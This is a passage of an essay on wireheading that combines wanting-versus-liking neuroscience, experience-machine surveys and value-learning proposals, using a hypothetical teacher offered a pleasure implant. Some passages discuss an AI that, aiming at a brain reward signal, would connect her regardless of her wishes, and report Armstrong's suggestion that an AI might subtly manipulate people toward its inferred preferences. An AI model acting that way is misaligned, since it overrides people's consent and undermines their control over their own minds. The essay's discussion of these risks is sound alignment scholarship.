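Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson explain this gap by separating wanting from liking. They define wanting as a motivational pull towards something, which need not be conscious or agree with the person's considered goals, and liking as the pleasure the thing gives. In *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), they attribute wanting to large and robust brain systems that include mesolimbic dopamine, a pathway that most researchers once took to be the source of pleasure. They attribute liking to smaller, more fragile systems that do not depend on dopamine.

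Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so an experimenter can measure liking without asking the animal to work for anything. Berridge had expected that if dopamine produced pleasure, destroying it would reduce the lip-licking. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall that rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet reacted normally when sugar solution reached their mouths. These rats could still learn to dislike a sweet taste. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without increasing their signs of liking it.

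Evidence from people supports the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give chocolate and milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about getting them. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a saline infusion or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to notice. They said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine they could not feel.

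Nguyen and Berridge (2025) showed a wider separation between wanting and enjoyment in *Wanting what hurts*. They used laser light to activate neurons in the central amygdala whenever a rat came within two centimetres of a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Control rats, whose untreated neurons didn't respond to the light, soon learned to avoid the rod and took fewer than two shocks a session on average. Rats in the two groups that became attracted to the rod took about 14. They also climbed over a barrier to reach it, ten to twelve times in a 20-minute session.

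Nguyen and Berridge also offered the light by itself, to test whether these rats simply enjoyed it enough to put up with the shocks. Only about 60 per cent of the rats worked for the light alone. The rest had still taken about 14 shocks a session, compared with about 17 for those that worked for it. This is good evidence that enjoying the light does not explain why the rats took the shocks, though the comparison included only eleven rats that did not work for the light, so it could have missed a modest effect. *The Erotic Button* describes the rats ignoring a harmless lever in favour of the shock, but the experiment never offered them that choice.

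The distinction between wanting and liking has held up better than the theory of addiction that Robinson and Berridge built on it. According to that theory, repeated drug use makes the wanting system oversensitive in vulnerable people, so their wanting grows even if their liking stays the same or falls. Critics doubt that this explains opioid addiction, citing brain scans in which heroin gave dependent users a euphoric high without measurable dopamine release. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) reply that such scans are insensitive and that the people scanned were on methadone. They concede that the human evidence is scant and somewhat contradictory, and that nobody has used scans to test whether repeated opioid use sensitises the dopamine system in people. If the critics are right about heroin, the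 scans weaken the theory of addiction but support the claim that pleasure does not need dopamine.

Two other 2026 papers keep the distinction between wanting and liking while adding to the theory. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* calls the theory "useful, but incomplete" because it pays little attention to what normally restrains motivation. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* treats wanting, liking and the expectation of pleasure as separate parts of its own framework.

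Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist, is more sceptical, calling the dissociation between wanting and liking only "apparent". He argues in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) that a reward is a goal, and that the same goal produces both the motivation to pursue it and the emotion on getting it. This would be efficient, since genes would have to specify the goal only once. His argument is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to go together when an animal pursues food or warmth, but a weaker one when an electrode stimulates the brain. The electrode can activate part of the system without supplying any of the goals the system evolved to pursue.

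### What an AI can infer from clinging

The standard choice rule in value learning assigns one number to each option. Suppose that the number behind Marta's behaviour is really a sum ℓ + d, where ℓ is the pleasure she gets from the implant and d is the extra wanting that it creates directly. If switching it off scores 0, the probability that she keeps it on is

P(keeps it on) = exp(β(ℓ + d)) / (exp(β(ℓ + d)) + 1).

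The quantities ℓ and d appear only as a sum. With β = 1 and ℓ + d = 4 (invented numbers, like the others below), she keeps it on 98 per cent of the time. She might love it (ℓ = 4, d = 0), or find it mildly unpleasant and be unable to leave it alone (ℓ = −1, d = 5). Watching her choose a thousand more times would give the AI a better estimate of the sum but would not show how much of it is ℓ and how much is d.

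In ordinary life, seeking something again is often decent evidence of enjoyment. Someone who keeps returning to a restaurant probably likes the food, because the restaurant has no direct access to the brain systems that make her want to return. An implant may act on those systems directly. Suppose an AI gives Marta a 50 per cent chance of enjoying the implant, and expects a 95 per cent chance that she will cling to it if she enjoys it and a 90 per cent chance if she doesn't. Seeing her cling to it should raise the AI's estimate that she enjoys it to about 51 per cent.

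Sotala pointed out in 2010 that stimulation could in principle produce either pleasure or desire without the other, so Marta's implant might produce only pleasure, only desire, or both.

| What the implant produces | How a connected day feels | What she does when someone reaches for the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure and desire | Wonderful | Resists |
| Desire without pleasure | Flat or unpleasant | Resists |
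| Pleasure without desire | Wonderful | Lets them turn it off |

An AI that learned only from the last column could not tell whether Marta enjoyed an implant or merely felt compelled to use it. It would also undervalue an implant that gave her pleasure without making her cling to it, although that might be the safest one to offer.

The AI could look for other evidence by asking Marta separately how much she enjoys the stimulation and how much she wants it to continue, as researchers now do in some chatbot trials. It could also watch for involuntary signs of pleasure, or notice whether she asks for help in resisting the device, as Portenoy's patient did. None of this is decisive, because an implant that changes her wants might also change what she reports. The cocaine users were mistaken about which button they were choosing, which suggests that people can be wrong about what they want.

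### Why the implant has little pull before she tries it

The difference between wanting and liking explains why Marta's later behaviour could mislead the AI, but not why her desires should change so much after connection if she already understood the offer. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers an explanation in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He thinks the human brain works roughly like a model-based reinforcement learning system. Such a system learns to predict the results of its actions and the reward that will follow, and chooses the plans it predicts will bring the most reward. It cannot use its reward function to evaluate an event that has never happened, so it has to experience the reward and learn from it.

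Byrnes pictures this as an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. The demon sees the reward signal and adjusts how much the agent desires something to match the reward it brought. But the demon doesn't understand the world, so it can't adjust a desire just because the agent has read about a reward. It waits for the reward, then strengthens the desire for whatever the agent was thinking about.

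A simple learning rule shows how this could reverse Marta's choice. Let V be how desirable the implant seems to her, r the reward it actually delivers and α the speed of learning. After each session,

V ← V + α(r − V).

Suppose teaching has a desirability of 6 for her, the untried implant has a desirability of 0 and delivers a reward of 10, and α is 0.5. After one session, V for the implant is 5, and she still prefers to teach. After a second, it is 7.5, and she wants the implant more than teaching. Knowing in advance that the reward would be 10 would not have changed this, because in this model V rises only when she receives the reward.

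The same account explains why learning some neuroscience doesn't make people crave brain stimulation. A child first learns that eating candy brings reward. Later she may learn that certain signals in her brain predict the same reward, but candy already predicts it, so the reward doesn't surprise her and she doesn't come to desire the signals themselves. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone has a weak wireheading drive, meaning they would like more reward if nothing else changed, but hardly anyone has a strong one, which would make reward the only thing they cared about.

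People can want an experience they haven't tried. Byrnes suggests that the brain also quickly assesses things such as whether a plan will lead to food, and weights these assessments according to the body's state, so a hungry person can want an unfamiliar dish. He cites salt-starved rats as animals that adapt in this way without trial and error. Marta could therefore want an implant before trying it if it resembled something she already wanted, but the appeal would come from the resemblance.

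Byrnes's account is a hypothesis about the brain, which he presents as simplified. It fits some of the animal evidence well. For example, rats that have stopped pressing for brain stimulation often start again after a free burst. Other evidence suggests that learning is only part of the explanation. When Nguyen and Berridge switched off the laser, the rats' contacts with the shock rod fell almost at once, to about 22 per cent of their earlier level in one group and below 15 per cent in the other, and they rose again when the laser came back on. The rats' attraction to the rod therefore seems to have depended largely on the laser's immediate effect on their brains. Drug sensitisation, by contrast, can last for months or years after the last dose. Depending on how the implant worked, Marta might lose interest as soon as it stopped, or go on craving it long after its removal.

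### Should the AI aim at human reward?

If desires are learned estimates of reward, an AI might bypass them and promote whatever scores highly on the brain's reward function, which trains those desires. The philosopher Patrick Butlin assesses this proposal in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). He finds some reason to believe that powerful AI systems with this target would help people lead good lives, but also considerable uncertainty, because several empirical and conceptual questions about human psychology remain open.

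Marta's reward function might assign value to events such as eating, resting and being with friends, or to a signal inside her brain. The implant supplies none of those events, so it may score badly under the first description, but under the second it could score higher than anything else in her life. The AI cannot tell which description is right from her history before connection, because the events and the signal have always occurred together. If the AI settled on the signal, it would have a reason to connect her regardless of what she said.

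An AI that maximised the reward signal that trains Marta's desires might still not make her happy. Byrnes cautions that this signal has a complicated relationship with felt pleasure. Maximising it could give her an overwhelming desire for something she barely enjoyed, so an AI that aimed at reward would still have to tell wanting from liking.

### An implant that she really would enjoy

The evidence does not rule out a device that reliably produces pleasure. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* reports on two patients who felt euphoria during stimulation of the amygdala. One laughed and said he "could do this all day", and the other felt happier than at any time since his monitoring session had begun. The effects were brief and occurred only at some settings, but both patients described the feeling itself as good. Studies of animals have also found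 small "hedonic hot spots" that increase signs of liking. According to *The Experience of Pleasure*, these are scattered from the cortex to the brainstem and overlap only partly with the classic reward system, so an engineer would have to aim at different targets to produce pleasure than to produce craving.

An engineer could also test whether the implant is pleasant without relying on whether users cling to it. Suppressing dopamine reduces people's wanting but leaves their liking largely intact, so users could rate the implant while a dopamine-suppressing drug weakened their desire for it. If they still called it intensely pleasant, compulsion would be a poor explanation of their ratings.

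Marta's implant, by stipulation, gives her intense pleasure, and it also makes her want to continue. So the AI can't justify leaving her unconnected by predicting that she would crave something she didn't enjoy. Her refusal needs another defence, and its strength depends partly on whether pleasure is all that matters in her life.

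## Is a person who refuses wireheading making a mistake?

Marta expects the implant to feel wonderful and declines it anyway. A hedonist would say she misunderstands what makes a life good. Wei Dai suggested in the 2010 thread that people who have never felt such pleasure may not know how much it would be worth to them, even by their own standards. Either criticism could be right even if the other is wrong.

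### The hedonist argument

The argument against Marta starts from hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain, in themselves, make a person's life go better or worse for her. On this view, friendship and success help a person only by changing how she feels.

1. Only the way her experiences feel makes her life better or worse for her.
2. With the implant, her experiences would feel much better than they otherwise would.
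3. So connecting would be better for her than refusing.
4. She refuses because she believes that refusing is better for her.
5. So she is mistaken about her own good.

The description of the implant guarantees premise 2. Premise 4 can fail even if hedonism is true, because Marta might refuse for her pupils' sake and accept that she will enjoy her own life less. Most people value more in life than their own well-being, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out. To show that she is mistaken in that case, a hedonist would have to argue that she should care only about pleasure, which goes well beyond a claim about what well-being consists of.

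That leaves premise 1. When denisbider defended wireheading in 2010, he mostly tried to explain why people resist it. He thought distrust of easy pleasure is useful now, because people who don't explore and master their surroundings suffer for it, but would stop being useful once an AI was looking after everyone. *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, an essay written in the hope that technology will abolish suffering, gives an evolutionary explanation for the resistance. Pleasure that wasn't about anything in the world would not have helped spread genes, so natural selection tied our feelings to objects and events, and our revulsion at wireheading is one result.

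These explanations might reduce our confidence in the revulsion, but natural selection also made pleasure attractive. If an evolutionary origin discredits Marta's attachment to teaching, it should discredit the attraction of pleasure too. A hedonist can answer that we know pleasure is good by feeling it. One commenter under denisbider's post argued similarly that pain is bad because of how it feels, not because people dislike it. This is a good reason to think that pleasure matters, but not that it is the only thing that does.

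The philosopher Matthew Silverstein defends hedonism by arguing that pleasure determines how all our desires form, including those that seem to aim at something else. On this view, Marta wants to teach because teaching has brought her pleasure. Byrnes similarly describes desires as learned estimates of reward. But a desire that pleasure produced need not be a desire for pleasure. Another commenter imagined being about to fall off a cliff. He would want a bystander who felt an urge to save him to pull him back, not to alter their own brain so that the urge felt satisfied. The bystander may have the urge because helping people feels good, but it is still an urge to save the man.

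### The experience machine

Philosophers usually test hedonism with a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Nozick asked readers to imagine floating in a tank while electrodes made them think and feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and asked whether they would plug in for life. He expected most people to refuse because they want to do certain things and not just experience doing them, want to be a certain sort of person, and want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

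In Nozick's 1989 version of the experience machine, users forget that they have plugged in, so the machine gives them false beliefs along with the pleasure. A user might believe that she has written a novel and that the friends she meets in the machine are real. Marta's implant would not deceive her, because she would know that she was connected and had stopped teaching. Someone who refuses the machine only to avoid being deceived therefore has no objection to the implant, but someone who refuses it because she wants to actually do things can object to both for that reason.

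The implant also offers less than the machine, since it supplies pleasure without even the appearance of a varied life. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, argued that Nozick's machine is a poor test because this variety can attract people who are not hedonists. She described a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure with no simulated world, and only about 5 per cent of respondents thought this would be a good future. Of the surveys discussed here, this one is the closest to wireheading, but it was about a future for all of humanity, so respondents may have been judging what humanity would lose instead of what would be best for one person.

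Refusals to wirehead can't prove hedonism false by themselves, because people might prefer something that isn't good for them. The more careful argument against hedonism is that many people care about reality for its own sake, and that the best explanation is that contact with reality really is good for them. Critics have therefore looked for a better explanation. The leading candidate is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that this bias explains the refusals best.

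### Do people only want to keep the life they have?

In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published experiments that reversed Nozick's question. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their lives in an experience machine, then asked whether they would like to disconnect. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

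Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students. Some read Nozick's scenario. Others read about Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and who had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good, and the students said which would be best for him. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave 81 people recruited online a similar story in which the two lives were equally enjoyable.

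In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) offered a hypothetical experience machine to American adults recruited online. In one version, all their family and friends had already accepted machines of their own, so participants would lose contact with them whether they accepted or refused.

| Choice | People asked | Share favouring the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's offer (Weijers 2013) | 79 | 16% |
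| Stay in the machine or leave for an undescribed life (De Brigard) | about 24 | 46% |
| Stay or leave for a rich life in Monaco (De Brigard) | about 24 | 50% |
| Stay or leave for prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| Boris, with more pleasure in the machine (Weijers 2013) | 77 | 55% |
| Boris, with equal pleasure (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |
| A machine for yourself (Weijers 2019) | 140 | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends already in machines (Weijers 2019) | 101 | 68% |

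If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, most of them should leave it when they get the chance. Only about half of De Brigard's students said they would, even when a life of luxury awaited them outside. He concluded that people are mainly averse to giving up the life they have known, and he still defends that explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). His groups were small, though, and a result of 50 per cent from 24 people is compatible with roughly 30 to 70 per cent in the wider population. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the share choosing reality fell to 13 per cent when he reversed the question, but that figure comes from the students who were told they would wake up in prison.

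Another philosopher, Basil Smith, doubts that the preference for a familiar life is a bias. People who left the machine would lose particular things they value, such as their relationships and their home, and he thinks it is rational to hold on to these. The 2019 survey gives him some support, because far more participants accepted the machine when refusing it would still leave them without their family and friends. Smith's point also applies to Marta, who would lose her work and her pupils, which she values for better reasons than already having them.

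Weijers's figures also help show how large the bias is. The share of people choosing reality was about 40 percentage points lower in the Boris story than in Nozick's scenario. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing irrelevant factors from the story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to dividing the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality. Only the last change isolates the effect of the status quo, although choosing for a stranger probably weakens the bias too. If the bias accounts for between 12 and 24 of the 84 per cent who refused Nozick's machine, it seems to be real but to explain well under half of the refusals. Even in the Boris story, 45 per cent chose reality over a much more enjoyable life.

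Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, found that acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent when they replaced the machine with a pill. Like Marta's implant, the pill changes how people feel without giving them a false picture of the world. So some people probably refuse the machine because they object to deception, or to tanks and electrodes. In the same research, 89 per cent would take a pill that improved their general functioning. People who disliked change itself would presumably have refused that pill too.

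We can't use De Brigard's reversal on Marta herself. If she had been connected for a year and we asked whether she wanted to disconnect, she would say no, but the implant would have produced that answer by changing her desires. Nozick's machine, by contrast, is supposed to leave its user's basic desires unchanged. To check Marta for status quo bias, we would have to ask her what somebody else in her position should do, as Weijers did with Boris.

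### How much can reality outweigh?

Rowland's participants chose reality by 73 to 8 when doing so would not reduce Boris's pleasure. Rowland infers that many people think both pleasure and reality are good for us, but choose the more pleasant option when the difference in pleasure is large. This would explain why so many favoured using the machine in Weijers's story about Boris, and why De Brigard's students preferred the machine to prison but not to Monaco.

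The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious flaw that Rowland's participants could not say the two lives were equally good, which is the answer a hedonist would give. Rowland had partly anticipated this objection. People who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the options, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, have a better reply to such comparisons. They think we are really making a moral judgement, because we can help other people in the real world but not in a machine. Rowland told participants to ignore the effects on others, but people may not be able to do this when asked.

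Equal-pleasure comparisons have another problem. Someone who was 99 per cent sure of hedonism would still choose reality, since it might be worth something and they would give up no pleasure by choosing it. The result therefore shows that reality can decide the choice when pleasure is equal, but not that it would outweigh the intense pleasure Marta is turning down.

This also means she could be wrong to refuse even if hedonism is false. Teaching might be good for her in itself, but not good enough to make up for what she would miss.

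### Wei Dai's argument from ignorance

Wei Dai's argument concerns that comparison and does not depend on hedonism.

1. Marta has never felt pleasure anything like the implant's.
2. People who have never felt anything like an experience may badly misjudge how much it would matter to them.
3. She would give up some of the other things she values for enough pleasure.
4. So the implant may be worth more to her than she thinks, perhaps enough to reverse her choice.

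The conclusion is only that someone who refuses wireheading might be mistaken and should be less sure of her refusal. Wei Dai developed the argument in an exchange with Paul Crowley, who accepted that wireheading would feel as good as anything can but wanted to go on thinking and doing things, even if that made him less happy. Wei Dai answered that Crowley didn't yet know how good wireheading would feel. Presumably, he said, Crowley would not accept a year of torture in return for a year of thinking and doing things. Somebody who had never felt much pain might accept, thinking torture wasn't so bad, and would be making a mistake. Wei Dai asked how Crowley knew he wasn't making the same mistake about pleasure.

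The comparison makes premise 2 plausible, but pleasure and pain may not be symmetrical. Crowley suggested that the value of happiness to him might have an upper limit, which it would approach but never exceed as his happiness increased. Wei Dai thought this quite possible but did not know whether it was true.

Whether Marta should refuse a permanent connection depends on how much pleasure can be worth to her. Suppose that, by her present standards, teaching contributes 5 to the value of her life and ordinary pleasures contribute 2. The connection would end both, so she should accept it only if the implant's pleasure is worth more than 7 to her. If the value of pleasure levels off at 6, she is right to refuse however good the implant feels, but if it levels off at 20, a strong enough implant would be worth having. She has never had pleasures worth more than 2, so she can't tell from experience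 which limit applies to her.

Wei Dai's ice-cream example shows how such an error could be discovered. Learning how the flavours taste corrects the choice of someone who just wants good ice cream, but not of someone who has ruled out blue ice cream. If Marta wants the most enjoyable life she can have, she is like the first person and should want the implant. If she wants the most enjoyable life in which she still teaches, she is like the second, and knowing how the implant feels would not change her mind.

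Sotala doubted that people who refuse wireheading lack any information that would change their minds. People choosing a home can lack such information. They tend to underestimate how much commuting will affect their happiness and overestimate the effect of extra space, and someone who wants to be happy might choose differently on learning this. But people who refuse wireheading already know that it would be the best feeling they could have. Knowing what it feels like is a different kind of knowledge, but he thought that a memory of bliss with no emotional pull would merely store the same fact in another format.

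Wei Dai replied that a person can know something is the best without knowing how good it is. Sotala conceded that knowing exactly how good it is might sway some people, though he expected few. They then disagreed mainly about how many people would change their minds, and neither had data on that. It is also unclear whether an AI could give Marta this knowledge without also giving her a craving.

### What anti-wireheading refutes

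*You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* began as a reply to a different argument:

1. Once connected, Marta would want to stay connected and would believe that she had been wrong to refuse.
2. If someone would want a thing after getting it, they were mistaken to refuse it beforehand.
3. So Marta is mistaken to refuse.

Sotala answered that an experience can change what a person wants by altering their brain. When that happens, the person has changed, but their earlier preference was not mistaken. The man in Sotala's anti-wireheading case would cling to his agony after experiencing it, yet he was plainly not wrong to refuse it beforehand, so premise 2 is false.

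The case doesn't count against Wei Dai's argument, which does not use that premise. It also isn't a problem for a hedonist, who would judge the man's life by how it felt and want to restore him at once. And it is consistent with a weaker form of premise 2, that being glad of something afterwards is often evidence that you were wrong to refuse it, as long as the thing didn't work directly on your desires.

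Sotala went further and claimed that no argument can show that people are wrong about what they want. Commenters disagreed. One accepted that wanting something different on Tuesday doesn't prove Monday's desire wrong, but pointed out that people might still be wrong on Monday about what they want that day. Sotala agreed that people can be mistaken about their wants in the everyday sense, and said he had meant something narrower. He had also allowed from the start that people can be wrong about whether they will like something, and Wei Dai's argument depends on little more than that.

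### Sushi and the eight ways to change your mind

One commenter compared two stories. In the first, you don't want to try sushi, a friend talks you into it, and you end up eating it all the time. In the second, you don't want to try wireheading, somebody talks you into it, and afterwards you don't want to stop. The stories follow the same pattern, but it seems natural to call only the reluctance to try sushi a mistake.

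A second commenter attributed the difference to what each person expects. The person who avoids sushi wrongly expects to say "Yuck!", while the person who avoids wireheading correctly expects to enjoy it immensely, so the refusal already takes the pleasure into account. This is the best short defence of Marta in the thread, but it works only if she is also roughly right about how intense the pleasure would be and how much that would matter to her, both of which Wei Dai questioned.

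The commenter who told the two stories added a third, in which someone forces a committed vegetarian to eat beef. The vegetarian likes it so much that he can't stop, although eating it distresses him. His dislike of beef wasn't based on how he expected it to taste, so his later appetite for it doesn't prove him wrong.

Wei Dai's list of the ways wants can change, which he took mostly from another contributor, helps separate these cases. The examples about Marta are new.

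| How the want changes | Wei Dai's verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving a logical uncertainty | Acceptable | Marta works out that her objection to the implant would also rule out painkillers, which she accepts |
| Updating on new evidence | Acceptable | She learns that the pleasure leaves her clear-headed |
| Correcting a past error of computation | Acceptable | She finds that she counted the same drawback twice |
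| Forgetting information | It depends | She forgets what she liked about teaching |
| Making a new error of computation | Unacceptable | She overlooks a drawback that she had previously counted |
| Unintentional physical modification | Unacceptable | A stroke ends her interest in music |
| Intentional physical modification | It depends | The implant makes her want more of itself |
| Other | It depends | |

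Wei Dai was asking which changes are acceptable, which is a slightly different question from which changes reveal a mistake. Marta might welcome a treatment that removed a craving for cigarettes, but she wouldn't have been mistaken about wanting them. Only the first three kinds of change can show that her earlier preference rested on ignorance or bad reasoning. Connecting her would combine two kinds of change, giving her new evidence about the feeling and strengthening her desire for it. If she then changed her mind, we couldn't tell from that alone which of the two had caused it.

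Another participant argued that small steps would lead people to choose wireheading. They would welcome a slight improvement to their minds, then a further one, and from the level just below full wireheading they would see that it was the right choice. On this view, refusing the whole sequence at the start would be "neurotic". But each step changes the person who judges the next one. A skilled enough engineer could presumably lead someone to anti-wireheading too, by increasing their taste for pain slightly before each increase in the pain. Their approval of every step would not show that they should have wanted the outcome.

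### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a more general account of such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could not have learned otherwise, such as what an unfamiliar fruit tastes like. She calls it personally transformative if it fundamentally changes your preferences or your sense of who you are. Having a child can be transformative in both ways, and so could Marta's implant.

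The usual theory of rational choice tells Marta to estimate how good each outcome would be for her, weight these values by their probabilities and take the option with the highest total. Paul argues that if the values depend on what it is like to live through the outcomes, Marta can't estimate them for a transformative experience. It is also unclear whether she should use her present preferences or her later ones. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become, or decline it because they don't want to find out.

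On this view, Wei Dai is right that Marta doesn't know what she is refusing. But anyone in her position would also know too little to accept the implant on the ground that its pleasure would be worth it. She can still refuse for reasons that don't depend on how the implant feels, such as a promise to her pupils.

Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, replied to Paul that people can be uncertain about values just as they are about facts. Marta doesn't need to know how much the connected life would be worth to her if she can assign probabilities to the possibilities. Take her present life as worth 7 again, and suppose she gives a 30 per cent chance that the connected life would be worth 12 by her present standards and a 70 per cent chance that it would be worth 3. Its expected value is

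0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.7,

so she should refuse. If good evidence raised the chance of the higher value to 60 per cent, the expected value would be 8.4 and she should accept.

Pettigrew's reply seems right about ignorance of the feeling. People often make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, and they can be uncertain about their own tastes too. Paul objects that Marta would be deciding a deeply personal matter from other people's reports instead of her own point of view. Reports about the implant may also be unreliable, because the obvious people to ask already have one, and it may have changed what they say about it.

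The calculation uses only Marta's present standards, so it does not settle how much weight her later standards deserve. She could decide to follow either her present or her later preferences without being wrong about any facts.

### Which mistakes Marta could be making

If Marta refuses because she expects a drugged stupor or boredom, she is wrong about the implant as the case describes it, and an accurate description would fix the mistake. If she expects intense pleasure but underestimates what it would be worth to her, she has misjudged her own values. That mistake is harder to detect, and she might make it even after sensibly weighing everything she knows. In the example with a 30 per cent chance of the higher value, refusing was reasonable, but she would still have been worse off for refusing if the higher value was the true one.

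A person who refuses wireheading for the sake of her own well-being would be making a philosophical error if hedonism were true. The surveys neither establish nor refute hedonism, but they make it hard to dismiss refusals in general as mere attachment to the status quo.

One way to narrow the possibilities is to ask Marta whether she would still refuse if the implant felt ten times better than she imagines. If she says she would think again, Wei Dai's argument applies to her and she has a reason to find out more. If she says she would still rather teach, she is probably not refusing because she underestimates the pleasure. She could be wrong about that too, since she is predicting her reaction to something she has never felt. But neither her ignorance of the feeling nor the prediction that she would cling to the implant once she had it is enough to show that she is wrong.

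## Should the AI follow the person's present preferences?

The simplest rule for the AI is to follow Marta's present preferences. She does not want a connected life, so the AI leaves her alone, whatever it predicts she would feel or want afterwards.

### Why only present preferences?

Jeff Kaufman's *Wireheading, Hedons, Preferences* (2012) imagines a society in which people work hard for fifteen years, then retire at 30 to a life of constant stimulation. A few people refuse. If only happiness matters, a government programme that wired them up by force could be right, perhaps even obligatory, because a lifetime of bliss would far outweigh the harm of forcing them. Kaufman found this repellent, so he considered satisfying people's preferences instead of maximising their joy.

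In a footnote, he limits this to current preferences. If future preferences also counted, supporters of the programme could answer that the holdouts, once they had experienced the stimulation, might want it to continue even more than they had wanted to avoid it. An AI that counted future preferences could justify almost any change to Marta by making the change thorough enough. An AI that follows only her present preferences gets no credit for satisfying a desire it created, unless she already wants to have that desire. For example, if Marta wished she enjoyed running, the AI could help her enjoy it.

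Kaufman also gives the counterexample of a small child who sits in front of a fire, points at a coal and insists, "Want! Want!" Parents shouldn't hand it over. But the child presumably also wants not to get burnt, and doesn't know that the two wants conflict. An AI that weighed everything the child wanted at that moment, and predicted the burn, would keep the coal away. The example is therefore a good objection to obeying requests, but a weaker one to following present preferences.

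Kaufman's other example is harder to answer. He imagines a society where heavy drinking during pregnancy is normal and people dismiss his warnings because "the baby doesn't care". The rule doesn't protect a fetus too young to have preferences, yet the child it becomes will suffer. Present preferences therefore can't be all that matters in ethics. The rule could still be right for Marta, who has plenty of preferences today. Kaufman reached no firm conclusion. He thought neither preferences nor happiness matched all his intuitions, but that happiness came closer.

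### Which of her present preferences?

Adults, too, can reach for things they don't want. Suppose Marta has told the AI never to connect her to the implant, but after a miserable day she presses a button that tells it to connect her. She also wishes she weren't tempted. Her present preferences conflict, because her choice favours the implant while her stated wish and her wish not to be tempted oppose it.

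Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that choices alone are not enough to define what people value. A drug addict may desire a drug and also desire not to desire it. In the Less Is More test, children point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. An AI that learned only from their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

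Sotala proposes that human values are concepts people have come to associate with reward, and that a value's strength shows at least partly in how good or bad the concept feels. He gives liking more weight than wanting, because wanting something without liking it seems closer to a compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. On this view, craving the implant without liking it would count for little.

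An implant that Marta really enjoyed is a harder case for this proposal. Sotala suggests that when the AI is unsure about a scenario, it should estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it, and use this to work out how much they would come to value it. The AI would then conclude that Marta would come to value a permanent connection a great deal. Sotala therefore adds a check that forbids the AI from rewriting a person's brain unless the person, given their values, would approve. This check protects Marta only if the AI applies it to the values she has before she is connected.

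The same check covers gentler influence. The AI may nudge people towards more easily satisfied values only if their existing values endorse the nudging. The check is less useful on the evening when Marta presses the button. Sotala admits that his framework does not fully explain internal conflicts, or why people act against their higher-order desires.

Stuart Armstrong has a more elaborate plan for combining a person's conflicting preferences. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which people give the AI assumptions and a method for combining preferences, and the AI uses them to infer what someone wants.

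Armstrong starts from partial preferences, his term for the comparisons people make in their minds between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich instead of poor. He hopes that relying on these features of a person's thinking will avoid his earlier result that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. The AI would discover many of them through short hypothetical questions, chosen to disturb the person's state of mind as little as possible. It would then weight the preferences and combine them into a single utility function for that person at roughly that time.

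A person's wishes about their own wishes raise or lower the weight those wishes get, but don't automatically override them. A vague desire to live up to some standard of behaviour need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person. This seems right, because wishes about wishes can be mistaken too. For example, someone brought up to be ashamed of all pleasure might wish not to enjoy music.

On the evening with the button, Marta's wish not to be tempted would reduce the weight given to her temptation. What she would say after connection would not count as a preference, since the function describes her as she is now. But Armstrong also wants to give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as permanent bliss, because familiar concepts may break down there. Her refusal of the implant would then count for less, and her everyday preferences, including her liking for pleasure,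 would count for more. He also suggests a slight penalty for ambiguous extreme situations. This would favour leaving her as she is, though a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh the penalty.

How long a period counts as "present" also matters. If the AI averaged Marta's preferences over a few minutes, it might give too much weight to a momentary urge. Averaging over several months would reduce the effect of the urge but give someone more time to manipulate her.

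Armstrong also expects people to object when a machine tells them what they really prefer. He has suggested that if the synthesised function were safe enough, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people towards accepting it. For Marta, such manipulation would remove much of the protection that made the present-preference rule attractive.

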